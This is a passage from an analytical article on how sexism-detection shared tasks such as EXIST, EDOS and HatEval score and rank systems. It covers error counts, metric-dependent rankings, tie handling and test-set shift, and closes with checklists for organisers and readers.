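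EXIST's official score, ICM, can be converted in the same way into a simple marking scheme for the yes-or-no question on tweets. Of the 1,807 test tweets that keep a single label, 46% are sexist. A correct "sexist" earns 1.13 points, a correct "not sexist" earns 0.88, and any error loses 2.01. These values follow from the two class sizes and reproduce the published scores of both trivial baselines. Compared with a correct answer, a miss lowers the score by only 8% more than a false alarm does, so ranking systems by ICM gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

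This gives approximate error counts for the competitions of 2024, described by Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2024) in *Overview of EXIST 2024*, and 2025, which used the same test tweets:

| Run | Normalised ICM | Errors on 1,807 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first place | 0.800 | 238 |
| 2024, second place | 0.799 | 239 |
| 2024, fifth place | 0.794 | 246 |
| 2025, first place | 0.841 | 190 |
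| 2025, second place | 0.817 | 219 |
| 2025, tenth place | 0.792 | 248 |

The 2024 winner led second place by one tweet. The 2025 winner led by 29, which is harder to attribute to chance. For a score close to accuracy, a quick test is whether the lead is at least about twice the square root of the number of posts that only one of the two systems got right. A lead of 29 passes if the two systems differ on fewer than about 220 tweets, which would be the case if they shared at least half of the winner's errors. That seems likely for systems trained on the same data, but confirming it requires their predictions.

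The winner's score is also too high on average, because luck helps decide who wins. If ten teams entered equally good systems that differed from one another about as much as the constructed system and its rival do, the top scorer would be about 0.035 above its true F1. With 84 entries, the excess would be about 0.055. A team that enters several runs has several chances to benefit from luck. In EXIST 2024, each team could enter up to three runs per task, and the top seven places in 2025 went to runs from only four teams.

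### A different score, a different order

EXIST ranks systems separately on hard labels and soft labels, and in 2025 a different system led each ranking. The table covers the yes-or-no task on tweets, for which Plaza and colleagues received 158 hard-label runs and 65 soft-label runs. They also publish cross-entropy for the soft labels but don't rank by it, so the last column is calculated from their figures.

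| Run | Rank on hard labels (ICM) | Rank on soft labels (ICM-Soft) | Rank on soft labels (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, run 1 | 1 | not entered | not entered |
| BERT-Simpson, run 1 | 8 | 11 | 34 |
| UMUTeam, run 2 | 11 | 41 | 4 |
| GrootWatch, run 1 | 16 | 1 | 11 |
| DaniReinon, run 3 | not entered | 5 | 1 |

Part of the reordering occurs because several of the best hard-label teams submitted no soft labels. The ranking also counts runs rather than teams, so GrootWatch's 16th place puts it behind only eight other teams. But UMUTeam's second run moved from 41st to 4th when only the measure changed. Which position is right depends on what the soft labels are for.

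The cross-entropy column leaves out two runs from one team, which scored 0.495 and 0.517. Valid probabilities cannot score below 0.547, the score of the annotators' vote shares, so these runs' probabilities probably didn't add up to one. The same runs ranked 56th and 52nd on ICM-Soft.

NYCU-NLP won both rankings in 2024. Its lead of 0.17 on soft labels over the best run from any other team may be partly due to the scoring. The team rounded its predictions to the shares that six annotators can produce, and the same step gained Erbani and colleagues 0.14 in 2023.

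The ranking also differs between ICM and positive-class F1, both of which EXIST publishes. The run ranked fourth by ICM in 2024 would be ninth by F1, and the run ranked second would be fifth.

EXIST appears to handle tied tweets differently when computing F1 and ICM. The organisers say they remove the 269 ties, which would leave 827 sexist tweets out of 1,807 and give a system that flags everything an F1 of 0.628. The published F1 for that baseline is 0.570, exactly what results if all 269 ties count as false alarms. The 2025 winner's scores also fit this explanation, since its ICM implies between 183 and 198 errors, and so an F1 of 0.88 or 0.89, but its published F1 is 0.817. Systems therefore seem to lose marks for flagging tweets that half of the annotators considered sexist. Anyone who compares a new system with these figures has to score ties in the same way, or the new system will appear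 several points better than it is.

### When the test posts differ from the training posts

Even with a large test set and a sensible score, a shared task can rank systems misleadingly if the test posts differ from the posts on which teams tuned their systems. This seems to have happened in HatEval, a 2019 shared task on hate against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets. Kirk and colleagues note that 89.1% of its top three systems' errors were false positives. In EDOS, false positives made up 38% of the 162 errors that all ten top systems shared.

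Kirk and colleagues attribute the contrast to their data, which contain subtle sexism without obvious keywords that systems would miss more often. This fits the EDOS errors but doesn't explain why the HatEval systems raised so many false alarms. A system that flags as many posts as are labelled hateful makes equal numbers of false alarms and misses, so a system with eight false alarms for every miss flags far too many posts. This happens when a threshold that suits the training posts is too low for the test posts, as in the earlier example.

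If most teams over-flag, the leaderboard partly reflects whose threshold happened to suit the test set. Teams can detect this problem without test labels by comparing the share of posts their system flags in the development and test sets. If it flags 40% of one and 70% of the other, the gap may not come from a difference in the amount of hate.

A development set can also favour the wrong design. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) entered EXIST 2026 with a system that combines text, image, sound and sensor data. A small selection of features worked best on the development videos, but the full set did better on the official test videos. The test set has only 674 videos, so chance may explain some of the reversal, but the team could not have known from its own data which version to prefer.

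EXIST's organisers reduced this risk for tweets by taking training posts from September 2021 to February 2022, development posts from May 2022 and test posts from August and September 2022. They also kept only one tweet per author. A development score with this split already reflects some of the loss on newer posts, so teams see that loss earlier than they would with a random split.

### Why scores from different tasks don't compare

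The winners of EDOS and EXIST 2025 faced similar questions about sexism, and their official scores look comparable:

| | EDOS | EXIST 2025, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that count towards the score | 4,000 | 1,807 |
| Share that is sexist | 24% | 46% |
| Contested posts | An expert decides | Three-three ties removed |
| Official score | Macro F1 | Normalised ICM |
| System that never flags | 0.431 | 0.278 |
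| Median entry | 0.832 | 0.735 |
| Winner | 0.875 | 0.841 |

If both winners are scored by macro F1, the EXIST winner leads with about 0.89, although the EDOS winner appears to be three points ahead. The gap is larger on the sexist class alone, where the EDOS winner scores about 0.81 and the EXIST winner scores about 0.88 with ties excluded.

Most of that gap comes from prevalence. If the EDOS winner kept its recall and false-positive rate on a test set that was 46% sexist, its F1 would rise from 0.81 to 0.86. Some of the rest probably comes from how the datasets treat contested posts, since EXIST removes the closest cases and EDOS keeps them. The remainder may come from differences in the posts, annotators, systems or definitions (EXIST's also covers tweets that criticise sexism), but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

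Agreement between annotators would help show how hard each task was. Kirk and colleagues give no coefficient for EDOS, but they released the individual labels, so anyone can calculate one. High scores may come from clear-cut posts, as they probably did in OffensEval 2020.

A trivial baseline shows roughly what a system can score without any skill. In the meme task of EXIST 2026, 59% of the training memes with a single label are sexist, according to counts from Chaviaras and colleagues. Flagging every one of these memes as sexist would score an F1 of about 0.75, or 0.67 if tied memes were also flagged and counted as false alarms. One team's F1 of 0.72 on the 2024 memes, which came from the same collection, therefore shows much less skill than the same score would on a corpus with 8% abuse.

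### Comparing years of the same task

A shared task can keep its name while its data and metric change between editions. EXIST 2021 measured systems by accuracy on tweets and Gab posts. The 2023 to 2025 editions used ICM on a new set of tweets. EXIST 2026 replaced tweets with memes and short videos, along with heart-rate, eye-tracking and brain-activity data from people who viewed them. It received 351 runs for the yes-or-no question on memes alone, and none of their scores can be compared with a tweet score from 2025.

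The scale may change even when the posts stay the same. After 2023, the organisers moved the zero point of the normalised soft score. For the yes-or-no question, the old and new zero points are so close that a good score changes by less than half a point. In the task on authors' intentions, they are far apart, and the best run of 2024, which scored 0.48 on the new scale, would have scored 0.84 on the old one.

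The tweet results of 2024 and 2025 can be compared because the test tweets and the scale stayed the same. On hard labels, the best system in 2025 made about 48 fewer errors than the best in 2024. The best soft-label score did not improve. All three of NYCU-NLP's 2024 runs scored higher on soft labels than any of the 65 runs entered in 2025, when the same team's best run came 17th.

Reusing a test set makes results comparable across years, but returning teams have already seen the tweets and know how their earlier ideas scored on them, so they can gradually fit their choices to that set. Some of the gain on hard labels may come from this. Organisers could keep part of the old test set for comparison, add new posts each year, and run last year's best system on the new posts. If it does as well there as the new winner, the apparent progress came from familiarity with the test.

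### A checklist for organisers

- **Plan the test set around the number of abusive posts.** A few hundred are enough to separate systems about three F1 points apart. Separating systems one point apart takes roughly ten times as many, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.
- **Fix the official score, the treatment of ties and the significance test in advance.** Systems that the test can't separate should share a place.
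- **Release all predictions with the labels.** The paired bootstrap needs nothing else, and Nava-Muñoz and colleagues offer free software, CompStats, that runs it for any score.
- **Rank teams, and limit their attempts.** EDOS allowed two submissions per team and still found accounts that had made more than ten.
- **Enter trivial baselines, and check their scores by hand.** The correct result for "flag everything" follows from the class sizes, so an error in the scoring program shows up at once.
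- **Reject invalid runs before scoring.** Probabilities that don't add up to one can produce scores that no honest system could reach.
- **Say how the test posts differ from the training posts** in date, source and selection, and draw the development set in the same way as the test set where possible.
- **Repeat the ranking with a second score**, and explain any large changes of position.

### A checklist for readers

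- **Look for the baseline first.** A score of 0.45 is close to worthless on EDOS, where a system that never flags anything gets 0.431.
- **Convert the lead into posts.** If it amounts to fewer posts than the labels are likely to have errors, ignore it.
- **Count the runs, not only the teams.** The more runs there are, the more the top score owes to luck. A score that a team published before the competition, or got on a later test set, is a better guide to what its system can do.
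- **Check whether the best entries all took part in the ranking you are reading.** A soft-label leader may have faced less than half as many rivals as the hard-label leader.
- **Treat a method's success as one observation.** A team that wins with a new training technique usually also has a larger model or more data, and a leaderboard can't separate the causes. An experiment that changes one thing at a time can.
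- **Compare two years only if the posts, labels, tie rule and scale are all the same.** If an overview doesn't state all four, compare the old system and the new one on one test set or leave the comparison out.
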